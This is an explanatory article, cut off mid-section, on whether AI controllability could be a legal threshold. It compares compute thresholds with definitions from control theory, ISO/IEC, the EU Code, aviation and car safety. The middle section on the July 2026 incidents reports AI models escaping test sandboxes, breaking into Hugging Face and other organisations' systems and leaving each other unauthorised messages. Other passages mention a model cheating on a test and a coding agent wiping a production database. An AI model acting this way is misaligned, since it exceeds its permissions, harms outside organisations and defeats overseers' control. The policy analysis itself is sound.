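# Can Controllability Be a Legal Threshold for Classifying AI Systems?

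## What must a definition do to work as a legal threshold?

An AI system's controllability is the degree to which a named operator can direct, correct and stop it under stated conditions. Lawmakers already write about its absence, as in California's statute on advanced AI, which mentions models that evade their developer's control. But to put systems that people can reliably control in one legal category and the rest in another, with different obligations for each, a regulator would need a definition that officials can apply to a real system and that somebody else can check. It is an open question whether such a definition is possible.

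The question has also become practical. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that risks which were hypothetical a year earlier are now on record. Models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. On 18 November 2026 California's governor announced next steps on mandatory safety standards (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must also send the Legislature its first recommendations on whether to change the legal definition of a "frontier model", a term for the most capable general-purpose models of their time, according to the state's listing for the *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. An official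 who is revising that definition and worries about loss of control has an obvious reason to ask whether controllability could be the threshold.

### Three jobs for a concept in a law

A concept such as control can appear in a statute as part of a classification criterion, a duty or an incident trigger. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, contains an example of each. A classification criterion decides which category a system belongs to, and therefore which obligations apply. The criterion in SB 53 is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A general-purpose model counts as a frontier model if its training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations. A duty is something the law requires once a system is in the category. For instance, large developers of frontier models must publish how they manage the risk that a model circumvents oversight while the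 company uses it internally. An incident trigger is an event that sets off a reporting duty or an emergency power. If loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury, the developer must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

SB 53 uses control in a duty and in an incident trigger, but not to classify systems, which is probably the hardest of the three jobs. An incident trigger matters only after something has happened, when investigators can use the logs to argue over whether it was loss of control. A duty can be somewhat vague because it binds companies that already know the law covers them. A classification criterion has to produce a result for every system, including systems nobody has built yet, before anything has gone wrong.

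### Rules, standards and vagueness

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) distinguished them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more to interpret and apply, because people have to work out what they mean before acting and an adjudicator has to do so again for past conduct. When people can find out at little cost how a rule applies to what they plan to do, they are also more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided only after they act.

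The 10²⁶ threshold is a rule. A statute covering "AI systems that humans cannot adequately control" would set a standard, and a developer would learn what "adequately" meant only when a court or an agency ruled on it. That could easily be too late for a law meant to prevent catastrophes. But Kaplow also separates when a law's content is set from how complex it is, so a rule can be long and technical. If lawmakers fixed in advance a procedure for testing whether operators can stop and correct a system, along with a pass mark, controllability would work as a rule, though it would take a lot of work to write.

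Constitutional law limits how vague a legal definition can be. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) quotes the leading EU and US tests. Under the EU principle of legal certainty, the Court of Justice held in 2009 that individuals "must be able to ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are". Under the US vagueness doctrine, which is based on due process, the Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute is invalid if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning".

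From these and other principles Schuett distils six requirements for a legal definition:

- It must not be over-inclusive, catching systems that need no regulation.
- It must not be under-inclusive, missing systems that do.
- It must be precise, so that one can clearly tell whether a given case falls under it.
- It must be understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge.
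- It should be practicable: someone can apply it with little effort, using information they typically have.
- It should be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

Schuett derives the "musts" from proportionality, effectiveness, legal certainty and the vagueness doctrine, and the "shoulds" from good legislative practice. The term "artificial intelligence" meets these requirements poorly because existing definitions are vague and over-inclusive. Schuett finds that definitions based on a capability do better, meeting the last four requirements but not the first two. For example, an industrial robot and a vending machine can both physically manipulate their surroundings, but only the robot poses much danger. Schuett suggests combining elements, such as a capability and a particular use.

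One of Schuett's sample capabilities, the ability to make decisions without human involvement, is meant partly to address loss of control, which gives controllability some support as a threshold. But the good rating for precision depends on capabilities that a system either has or lacks, and controllability comes in degrees. A law that used it would have to choose a cut-off and defend it. Schuett is also doubtful about harder cases, and expects any legal definition of general intelligence to be too vague.

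### Six tests for a criterion

California's lawmakers set out what they think a good definition needs in section 22757.14(b) of the code, which SB 53 added. The section lists five things for the Department of Technology to take into account when it recommends changes. Two concern process, namely similar thresholds elsewhere and input from stakeholders. The other three, which the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page reproduces, concern the definition itself: whether a developer can determine before training or deployment that the law will cover it, how simple that determination is, and whether parties other than the developer can verify it.

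These requirements closely match three considerations in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert working group wrote at the governor's request. The working group reasoned that a regulator can hardly expect a developer to follow rules about training data if the developer learns only after deployment that the rules applied. It added that implementation may stall in disputes over measurement if there is no broad agreement on how to measure a quantity. To support outside verification, it cited an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that many companies may decide they are not in scope if the decision is theirs alone.

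Put together, the two lists yield six tests for any proposed criterion:

1. It tracks the danger. It catches the systems that the law is there to address and misses few of them, and this stays true as the technology changes.
2. It is clear. Two competent people with the same facts reach the same answer without great effort.
3. Developers can know in advance which side of the line they will be on, ideally before training.
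4. Outsiders can check the answer.
5. It is stable across contexts. The same system gets the same classification whoever operates it and whatever tools they connect to it.
6. It resists gaming. A developer cannot easily get onto the convenient side of the line without making the system any safer.

The list is this reference's own synthesis. Tests 1 and 2 condense Schuett's requirements, and the second also covers simplicity, which comes from SB 53. Tests 3 and 4 come from SB 53 as well. The last two were added with controllability in mind, because a system may obey one operator in one setting but not a different operator in another setting, and because any measurement that decides a company's legal obligations gives the company a reason to try to influence the result.

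### Scoring training compute

Training compute is the criterion already in force, so it makes a fair test case. California sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act (copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" above 10²⁵ operations. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, found both thresholds still in place in October 2026, with New York using California's figure.

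Compute does well on clarity. The Californian working group judged that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it. It is less clear how to count the operations behind synthetic training data, or behind a large model that a developer uses to train a smaller one to imitate it (distillation). SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its definition mentions neither synthetic data nor distillation. The EU's compute number is clearer than "systemic risk", the category it is used to identify. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that "systemic risk" in the AI Act works less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for uncertainty about the models.

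Compute's greatest strength as a threshold is that developers can know in advance whether they will cross it. They can estimate how much compute a training run will use because they have to budget for it, and SB 53 covers anyone who has started a training run and intends to cross the threshold.

Outsiders can check training compute only to a moderate degree. Companies that run or monitor data centres may be able to verify a training run. *The Closing Window* (2026) says this depends on advanced models still needing large, monitored clusters, and warns that training spread over many small clusters could undermine it. Everyone else depends on disclosures from developers, who usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons.

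Compute passes the fifth test because the number of training operations stays the same across contexts, whoever uses the model. The danger, however, depends on how the model is used. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that an ability which takes 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model reasons at length or samples many answers. Connecting a modest model to tools and memory can have a similar effect. Training compute doesn't measure these factors, which matter for the first test.

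Compute thresholds are vulnerable to gaming. Ansari summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding an existing model, and using a lot of computation when the model is run. SB 53's counting rule limits the first. No rule for counting training operations can prevent the last, because it needs no extra training.

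### Does compute still track the danger?

That leaves the first test, which critics have focused on. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, algorithmic efficiency has historically doubled every 16 months. At that pace, the computation needed for a given ability falls from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, or from the Californian threshold to the European one, in about four and a half years. Sara Hooker, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and hard-coded thresholds shortsighted.

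On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold had left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ instead.

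The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the figure includes the later stages of training, so it is roughly the quantity that SB 53 counts. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the very strongest models to be above the line. Anthropic also expects the lower threshold to burden it more than most competitors, which makes its disclosure somewhat more credible than a company's usual advice on its own regulation. Even on a cautious reading of "most", some frontier-advancing models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

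Some critics instead object that the threshold is too low. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said on 30 November that 10²⁵ FLOPs is about a hundred times below the roughly 10²⁷ of leading models and would raise costs for smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). The EU has had a similar debate for longer. France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to spare local firms (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months, and the European Commission had not committed to any update (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

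McCandlish and Sacks could both be right about the numbers. If they are, models at or near the frontier differ in training compute by a factor of ten or more, and no single compute threshold will sort them well. Lowering the threshold would catch more dangerous models but also more harmless ones, and raising it would catch fewer of both. No other measure is obviously better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) examines pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The paper finds drawbacks to basing a limit on it, including that it misses what later reinforcement learning adds.

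Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept the criticism and reply that the threshold is only a first filter. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), governments use compute as a proxy because it exempts almost everyone, since only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. The Californian working group concluded that compute thresholds, if governments use them at all, may work best as a cheap initial screen for developers who warrant a closer look. Ansari, a critic of the thresholds, would also keep them as a "pre-screen".

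This reply is good, but it suits the EU better than California. According to the working group, the AI Act also lets the regulator consider benchmark results, user numbers and other indicators, and a scientific panel can flag risky models below the threshold. SB 53 has no second stage, so a model under 10²⁶ is not a frontier model, and developers are encouraged but not required to report incidents involving it. Changing the number takes a new statute because, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition with the annual report.

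A filter also has to be set low enough to miss very little, which favours 10²⁵. The strength of Sacks's objection about cost then depends on what happens to the developers the filter catches. A low threshold costs them little if a quick examination releases most of them, but not if the full set of duties applies at once. The examination would need its own criterion, more closely tied to the danger than compute is, and controllability might serve as that criterion.

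## What does it mean for an AI system to be controllable?

Controllability can only serve as a legal threshold if regulators and developers mean the same thing by it, which they currently don't. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quoted the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who called AI models "fundamentally unpredictable and ultimately uncontrollable". The remark could mean that nobody can stop such models, or only that nobody can steer them perfectly. Official definitions are not much clearer. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for an agreed definition of loss of control and found none, including in other safety-critical industries. In the car industry, loss of control can refer to a skid, and in nuclear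 power to a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

Control has four distinct meanings here, which come from control theory, engineering standards, an EU code for AI developers, and recent work on what people can achieve in a world with AI.

### Steering between any two states

The oldest exact definition of controllability comes from control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and chemical plants. A system's state is a list of numbers describing it at a given moment, such as a train's position and speed. The system is controllable if, for any starting state and any target state, some input moves it from one to the other in finite time.

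For linear systems there is a simple test, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published around 1960. Suppose the state x consists of n variables and changes according to

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here u is the input that the operator chooses. The matrix A describes how the state changes on its own, and B describes how the input affects the state. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix formed by placing B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B side by side has rank n, meaning that n of its columns are linearly independent.

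Take two variables and let A = diag(1, 2), so that without intervention x₁ grows at rate 1 and x₂ at rate 2. If B = (1, 0), then AB = (1, 0) as well. Two identical columns have rank 1, so the system fails. Written out, the equations are dx₁/dt = x₁ + u and dx₂/dt = 2x₂, and the input never touches x₂. If B = (1, 1), then AB = (1, 2). These columns are independent, the rank is 2 and the system passes. The operator still has only one input, which pushes both variables equally. But because the variables grow at different rates, well-timed pushes can bring them to any pair of values. (If they grew at the same rate, the system would fail again, since no push could change the way the gap between them develops.)

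Passing Kalman's test doesn't guarantee that a system can be controlled in practice. The condition sets no limit on the size of the input, so a system can pass even if moving it would take an impossibly large one. The condition is also stricter than safety requires. If x₂ shrank to zero by itself, the system with B = (1, 0) would still fail the test, but the failure would be harmless.

None of this carries over directly to language-model agents. Kalman's test needs a known linear equation, and nobody has one for a large neural network, let alone for the network together with the files, websites and other agents it interacts with. The operator also types text instead of turning a dial. Researchers have therefore adapted the definition. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that treats a language model as a dynamical system, which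 people can steer through prompts, parameter edits or changes to its internal activations. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) defines a model as controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text leads the model to it almost surely within a limited number of steps. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) offers a version that researchers can test statistically. *GenCtrl* (2026) finds that current language and image models are seldom controllable on simple tasks.

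These definitions would be perverse as law. A model would count as perfectly controllable if prompts could make it produce any sentence, including instructions for building a weapon, while a model that always refused to give such instructions would count as less controllable. The definitions also require only that a suitable prompt exists, even if the operator can't find it, and an attacker who found it would have as much control as an operator who did.

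### Watching and intervening

Engineers define controllability more practically. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, describes it as the property that allows a controller, either an authorised human or another external agent, to intervene in how an AI system functions. The system must be able to represent its states to the controller well enough to be controlled, and it must be able to accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

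The condition about states, or observability, is easy to forget, but a stop button is not much use to someone who doesn't know that anything is wrong. ISO/IEC recommends that designers define states that last long enough for people to test and that qualified staff can observe through logs or other technical means.

Much of the specification concerns the transfer of control from one controller to another, as when a driver takes over from an automated car. One party releases a set of control points, such as switches, and the other takes them over. Ideally, the transfer stays within reasonable limits of time, energy and complexity and interrupts neither side much. Exercising control also uses resources and can have side effects on the surroundings. These are negligible when stopping a chatbot but might be large when stopping an agent halfway through reconfiguring a power grid, and an operator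 who knows this may hesitate.

ISO/IEC also defines an "out of control state", in which a system is unsafe and cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions, for example because communication has broken down. In this sense, engineers build controllability into an AI system, with one part that does the work and a separate part through which somebody controls it. This description suits industrial machinery, but it fits less well for an agent that can find and exploit weaknesses in the software around it, including the part meant to control it.

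### Directing, modifying and shutting down

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, a voluntary means of complying with the AI Act, describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). Possible sources of the risk include deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. This description implies that a controllable model is one that people can reliably direct, modify and shut down. The Code's wording doesn't specify which people or under what circumstances, so a usable definition also has to name an operator and state the conditions.

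The word "or" in the Code could mean that control is lost once people lose any one of the three abilities, or only once they lose all three. Stix and colleagues think that losing the ability to reliably direct a system is arguably enough, in which case loss of control already happens. Their examples are a model that cheats to get a high score on a test and a coding system that wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Neither example comes close to meeting the much higher bar in the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment. The report counts only scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

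Stix and colleagues classify loss-of-control events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to keep the AI system from doing more damage and to halt the damage already under way. They define "deviations" as minor events that people can contain fairly easily, with losses of up to roughly $1.4 billion. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

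The scheme rests on little evidence. Stix and colleagues extracted 40 loss-of-control scenarios from 130 works, and only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic impact. They used the same estimate for both severity and persistence, so their graph can't separate a brief disaster from a mild but persistent problem. A more basic problem for classification is that both measures describe events. They could help a legislator word an incident trigger, but a system that hasn't caused an event yet has no score on either.

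### Setting goals and achieving them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of people rather than the machine. Under its definition, people are in control when they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is one or more desired states of the world. Achieving a goal doesn't count as control if the outcome was inevitable, like the sunrise, or came about by luck.

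Being in control then requires four things. People must be able to set and revise their goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, which cyberneticists call requisite variety. The goals of the parts, such as a company's drivers, must also fit the goals of the whole.

On this account, people can lose control even if every AI system obeys its operator. Chin and colleagues mention courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence. Each fake might come from a model that did exactly what its user asked, and the court would still be less able to do its job. People might also keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI systems around them.

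This meaning probably matters most, but it is the least useful for classifying systems. Chin and colleagues deliberately let the context determine what counts as "plausible" and "reliable". Their definition also describes a property of people and organisations, which no inspector could find by examining a model.

### A thermostat and a model with published weights

All four meanings give roughly the same answer for a thermostat connected to a heater and an air conditioner. Somebody can move the room from any temperature to any other within the equipment's range. The thermostat displays its reading and accepts a new setting, people can switch it off, and whoever asks for 20°C gets it. But a tenant cannot control the temperature if the landlord has locked the dial. And if a heatwave overwhelms the air conditioner, the owner no longer gets the desired temperature, although the device still responds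 to every command.

By the functional and the engineering definitions, a model with published weights is controllable for one party and uncontrollable for another. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model on their own hardware. That person has more control than the user of an ordinary chatbot, because they can retrain the model as well as prompt it, add their own logs and switch off their copy. The developer cannot recall the copies or shut them down. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, developers can keep significant control over how people use closed models but have very little over how they use open ones.

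Whether an AI system is controllable depends on whose goals one has in mind. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026, its staff first tried to defend it with a model from a leading US laboratory. That model's guardrails hindered them, Kahn and Forlini report, and they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For Hugging Face, the open model was the controllable one. But the freedom that helped the defenders also lets malicious users remove safeguards, to the detriment of the people they attack.

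### The July 2026 incidents

Models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability carried out the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet and, from about 10 July, broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to their test. Their scores did not improve. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the attack. The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. In an earlier post, OpenAI (2026) had reported that they also accessed four accounts on other services. OpenAI found no effect on its products or its customers' data. Afterwards it quarantined the main model and delayed its frontier training runs.

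OpenAI had several chances to step in earlier. Agents began leaving each other unauthorised messages on 12 May and reached the internet on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage on 4 July, staff rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing, and the agents were online again by 8 July. OpenAI began stopping the runs only after another alert on 19 July. The company disclosed its role two days later.

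That disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest was in April. In the most serious one, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted all its cyber evaluations the same day and contacted the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

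The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had its own incident the same week. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of them, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of an alert on 28 July, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

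The four meanings sort the three cases like this:

| Meaning of control | Thermostat | Published weights | July 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some input reaches any state | Controllable within its range | Very controllable for whoever holds a copy | Arguably controllable throughout |
| A controller can observe and intervene | Controllable | Yes for the user, no for the developer | Intervention worked, observation came late |
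| People can reliably direct, modify or shut down | Controllable | Yes for the user's own copy, no for the developer | Direction failed, shutdown worked |
| People achieve the goals they set | Usually | Depends on whose goals | Lost, also by people who never ran the models |

The control-theory verdict follows from the definition, odd as it looks, because the definition requires only that some input would have worked. Anthropic considers it likely that its models would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were out of scope. Under the definition, that prompt counts as a possible input even though nobody wrote it.

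Under the engineering definition, whether the models were controllable depends on what it takes for a system to "represent" its states. Transcripts recorded what the models did and often their reasoning, so staff could have known, but they found out days or months late. If that delay counts as a failure of observability, the models were not controllable. Even then, they were not in ISO/IEC's out of control state, because they could still receive and execute an instruction to stop. None of the three organisations reports a run that continued after staff had ended it.

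Under the EU Code, whether control was lost depends on how the "or" in its definition is read. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all failed to direct AI systems reliably. If that is enough, all three lost control, but if shutdown must also fail, none of them did. Loss of control is clearest under the outcome definition, because OpenAI wanted to find out how well its models could hack and instead got an elaborate attempt at cheating, while Hugging Face temporarily couldn't keep its own data private.

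Anthropic maintains that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had evidence that everything around them was simulated. This is fair for two of the three incidents, but less so for the one in which the model continued after identifying its target as real. The distinction matters less for control, because in the safety-engineering approach that Barrett and colleagues apply to AI, control is lost when a system leaves its safety constraints. This can happen even when every component behaves as intended.

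### Autonomy, capability, alignment, corrigibility and containment

People often use controllability interchangeably with several other terms, and a law that confused them would catch the wrong systems.

Autonomy is how much a system does without human involvement. A thermostat can run all winter without anyone touching it and still be fully controllable. Capability is what a system can do. More capable models are harder to keep under control because they have more ways around a barrier, but capability and controllability are different properties. Anthropic's models used only basic techniques in their intrusions, and they got out because a connection was open.

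A system is aligned to the extent that it pursues what people want from it. The three Claude models differed in this respect. The oldest continued its attack after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. That is encouraging evidence about alignment, although Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. It isn't evidence of controllability, because no operator had told the model to stop or even knew there was something to stop.

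Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting. It makes control much easier but doesn't guarantee it, since even a perfectly corrigible agent is not under its operator's control if nobody is watching it. Control also doesn't require corrigibility. An agent that would resist correction if it could may still be controllable as long as somebody else can shut off its power.

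Containment consists of barriers that limit what a system can reach. The barriers failed at OpenAI but not at AISI, because AISI staff had deliberately allowed internet access for the exercise and no agent tried to break out of the secure test environment. The AISI agents still did things that nobody had sanctioned, so a regulator who checked only for escapes would have missed the incident.

### A relation that comes in degrees

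A claim that a model is controllable is incomplete unless it specifies who operates the model and in what setting.

Mythos 5 shows how much controllability depends on the operator. During Anthropic's tests it reached outside systems, and nobody noticed until the review in July. At AISI, staff shut it down within an hour of an alert, but that was three days after its first unsanctioned action. Controllability can also decline without any change to the model, because operators change over time. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 experts, found that human oversight degrades as agents prove useful. People review the output less critically, lose track of what the agent has done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up.

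Stix and colleagues identify three features of a system's setting that people can adjust without changing the model. The deployment context is what the system is for and where it runs. Affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and permissions are what its operators authorise it to do with them. An agent that may only read a database is easier to control than the same agent with permission to delete it. The setting of the laboratories' tests was unusual because staff had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. According to Anthropic, the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour.

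Controllability therefore meets the requirement of stability across contexts only if the law either fixes the operator and the setting, for instance by specifying a standard test, or classifies each deployment instead of each model.

Controllability also comes in degrees, on more than one scale. Kalman's condition is either met or not, but control theorists can also calculate how much effort it takes to reach a given state, and ISO/IEC provides for levels of controllability. For an AI agent, the relevant quantities include how often it follows an instruction, how quickly, and how much doing so disrupts everything that depends on the agent. An agent can do better than another on one of these measures and worse on the next. For example, one agent might stop within a second on 99 occasions out of 100, while another might always stop but take an hour. Which is more controllable depends on how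 much damage each could do in the meantime, so a legislator would have to decide how to weigh reliability against speed before choosing a pass mark.

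## Where has the law already used controllability as a test?

Aviation regulators set a minimum standard for controllability decades ago. In the US, a manufacturer that wants to certify an airliner must show that pilots can control it, and the regulation limits how much force they may need to apply to the controls. Carmakers and the authorities that approve cars also test for controllability. China's technology rules and the law of war refer to control too, but they did so long before there was an agreed test for it, and there is still none for autonomous weapons.

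### Aircraft

The US rule for large aeroplanes, *14 CFR § 25.143* (2014), dates from 1964 and requires an aeroplane to be "safely controllable and maneuverable" during takeoff, climb, level flight, descent and landing. Pilots must be able to move smoothly from one flight condition to any other "without exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength", and without danger of overloading the structure. They must be able to do this under any probable operating conditions, including the sudden failure of the most critical engine.

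The rule doesn't define "safely controllable". By itself the phrase would be a standard in Kaplow's sense, but the regulation also sets the maximum force, in pounds, that a pilot may need during the tests:

| Use of the controls | Pitch (nose up or down) | Roll | Yaw (nose left or right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, two hands available | 75 | 50 | – |
| Short, one hand available | 50 | 25 | – |
| Short, pedals | – | – | 150 |
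| Long | 10 | 5 | 20 |

The rule allows a control to require up to 75 pounds of pull for a moment, but no more than 10 over a longer period. It also fixes much of the test procedure. Pilots must follow approved procedures or conventional practice. The aeroplane must start as close as practical to balanced flight, and it must pass with ice on it and the critical engine off. Control can also be too easy, so the forces must not be so low that a pilot could readily overstress the aeroplane by accident.

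Some of the assessment still requires judgement, since no table defines exceptional skill. The European counterpart, EASA's *CS 25.143 General*, has similar force limits. For a go-around, in which the pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away, it also requires an assessment of the crew's workload and of the risk that acceleration will give them a false sense of the aircraft's attitude. A recent US rule for light-sport aircraft, *14 CFR 22.105* (2025), has no force limits. It requires only that the aircraft be "consistently and predictably controllable" and not demand exceptional skill, alertness or strength. That leaves much more to interpretation, though interpreters can draw on decades of flight testing.

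A controllability test also depends on what its designers assume about the pilot. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. US accident investigators found that Boeing had assumed pilots would promptly recognise and counter such a malfunction, without adequately considering how they would react with several other alarms going off at once. The aircraft had passed certification, including the rules on controllability, so numerical limits on force are not enough if the pilot doesn't understand what is happening.

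### How carmakers rate a hazard

ISO 26262 is a voluntary international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Although it is not a law, it comes closer than any of the legal examples to using controllability as a classification criterion.

The standard defines controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the driver's timely reactions, according to Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues' *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The driver in question is an average one, in suitable condition and with standard training, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. Engineers first list the ways in which a system could malfunction and the driving situations in which this could happen. They then rate each combination on three scales, which Electronic Design's *Understanding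 ISO 26262 ASILs* sets out:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure, the probability of being in the situation, runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability).
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The sum of the three numbers determines the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The maximum sum, 10, corresponds to ASIL D, which has the strictest safety requirements. A sum of 9 corresponds to ASIL C, 8 to B and 7 to A. If the sum is lower or any of the ratings is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

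Suppose that a fault could make a lane-centring system steer a car towards the next lane at motorway speed. A collision could kill someone, so severity is S3, and people drive on motorways all the time, so exposure is E4. The level then depends entirely on how many drivers could steer back in time:

| Controllability | Drivers who can avoid the harm | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Practically all | – | None |
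| C1 | At least 99% | 8 | ASIL B |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | 9 | ASIL C |
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | 10 | ASIL D |

At ASIL D, for instance, dangerous hardware failures must occur less than once in 100 million operating hours. The carmaker can get a lower rating by limiting how strongly the system can turn the wheel, which gives drivers a better chance of countering the fault. A criterion should reward this way of avoiding stricter requirements, because it makes the car safer. But carmakers do the rating themselves, so they can also get a lower rating by overestimating what drivers can do.

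Because controllability changes with the operator and the setting, engineers using ISO 26262 assume an average driver and rate each malfunction separately in each situation. They therefore never classify a whole car as controllable or uncontrollable. The same steering fault might be C3 on a motorway and C1 in a car park.

### Trials with drivers

A European industry code of practice from 2009 describes trials that manufacturers can use to find out how many drivers can cope with a fault. Ordinary drivers who don't know what is about to happen drive a real car or a simulator, and the experimenters trigger the fault during the drive, for example by making the car brake for no reason. A run counts as a pass only if the driver avoids the crash.

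The situation has to feel threatening, or drivers won't react as they would on the road, but the experimenters can't cause real accidents. Sometimes they use soft targets that a car can hit without harm. They also don't need a collision, because they can work out the last moment at which braking or swerving could still have prevented one and check whether the driver reacted before then and strongly enough.

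Under the code, 20 valid runs without a failure count as evidence for C2, although statistically they show only that at least about 85% of drivers would cope. Proving C1 with test drivers is too laborious, according to the code, so engineers commonly rely on expert judgement to distinguish C1 from C2. Part of the classification is therefore an educated guess, even in an industry with a precise definition, a standard driver and a simple pass criterion.

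The results of a trial on one system also may not apply to another. Drivers who can handle one system's unwanted braking may do worse with a system that brakes harder, so the manufacturer has to pay for another trial.

### Faults, misjudgements and missing drivers

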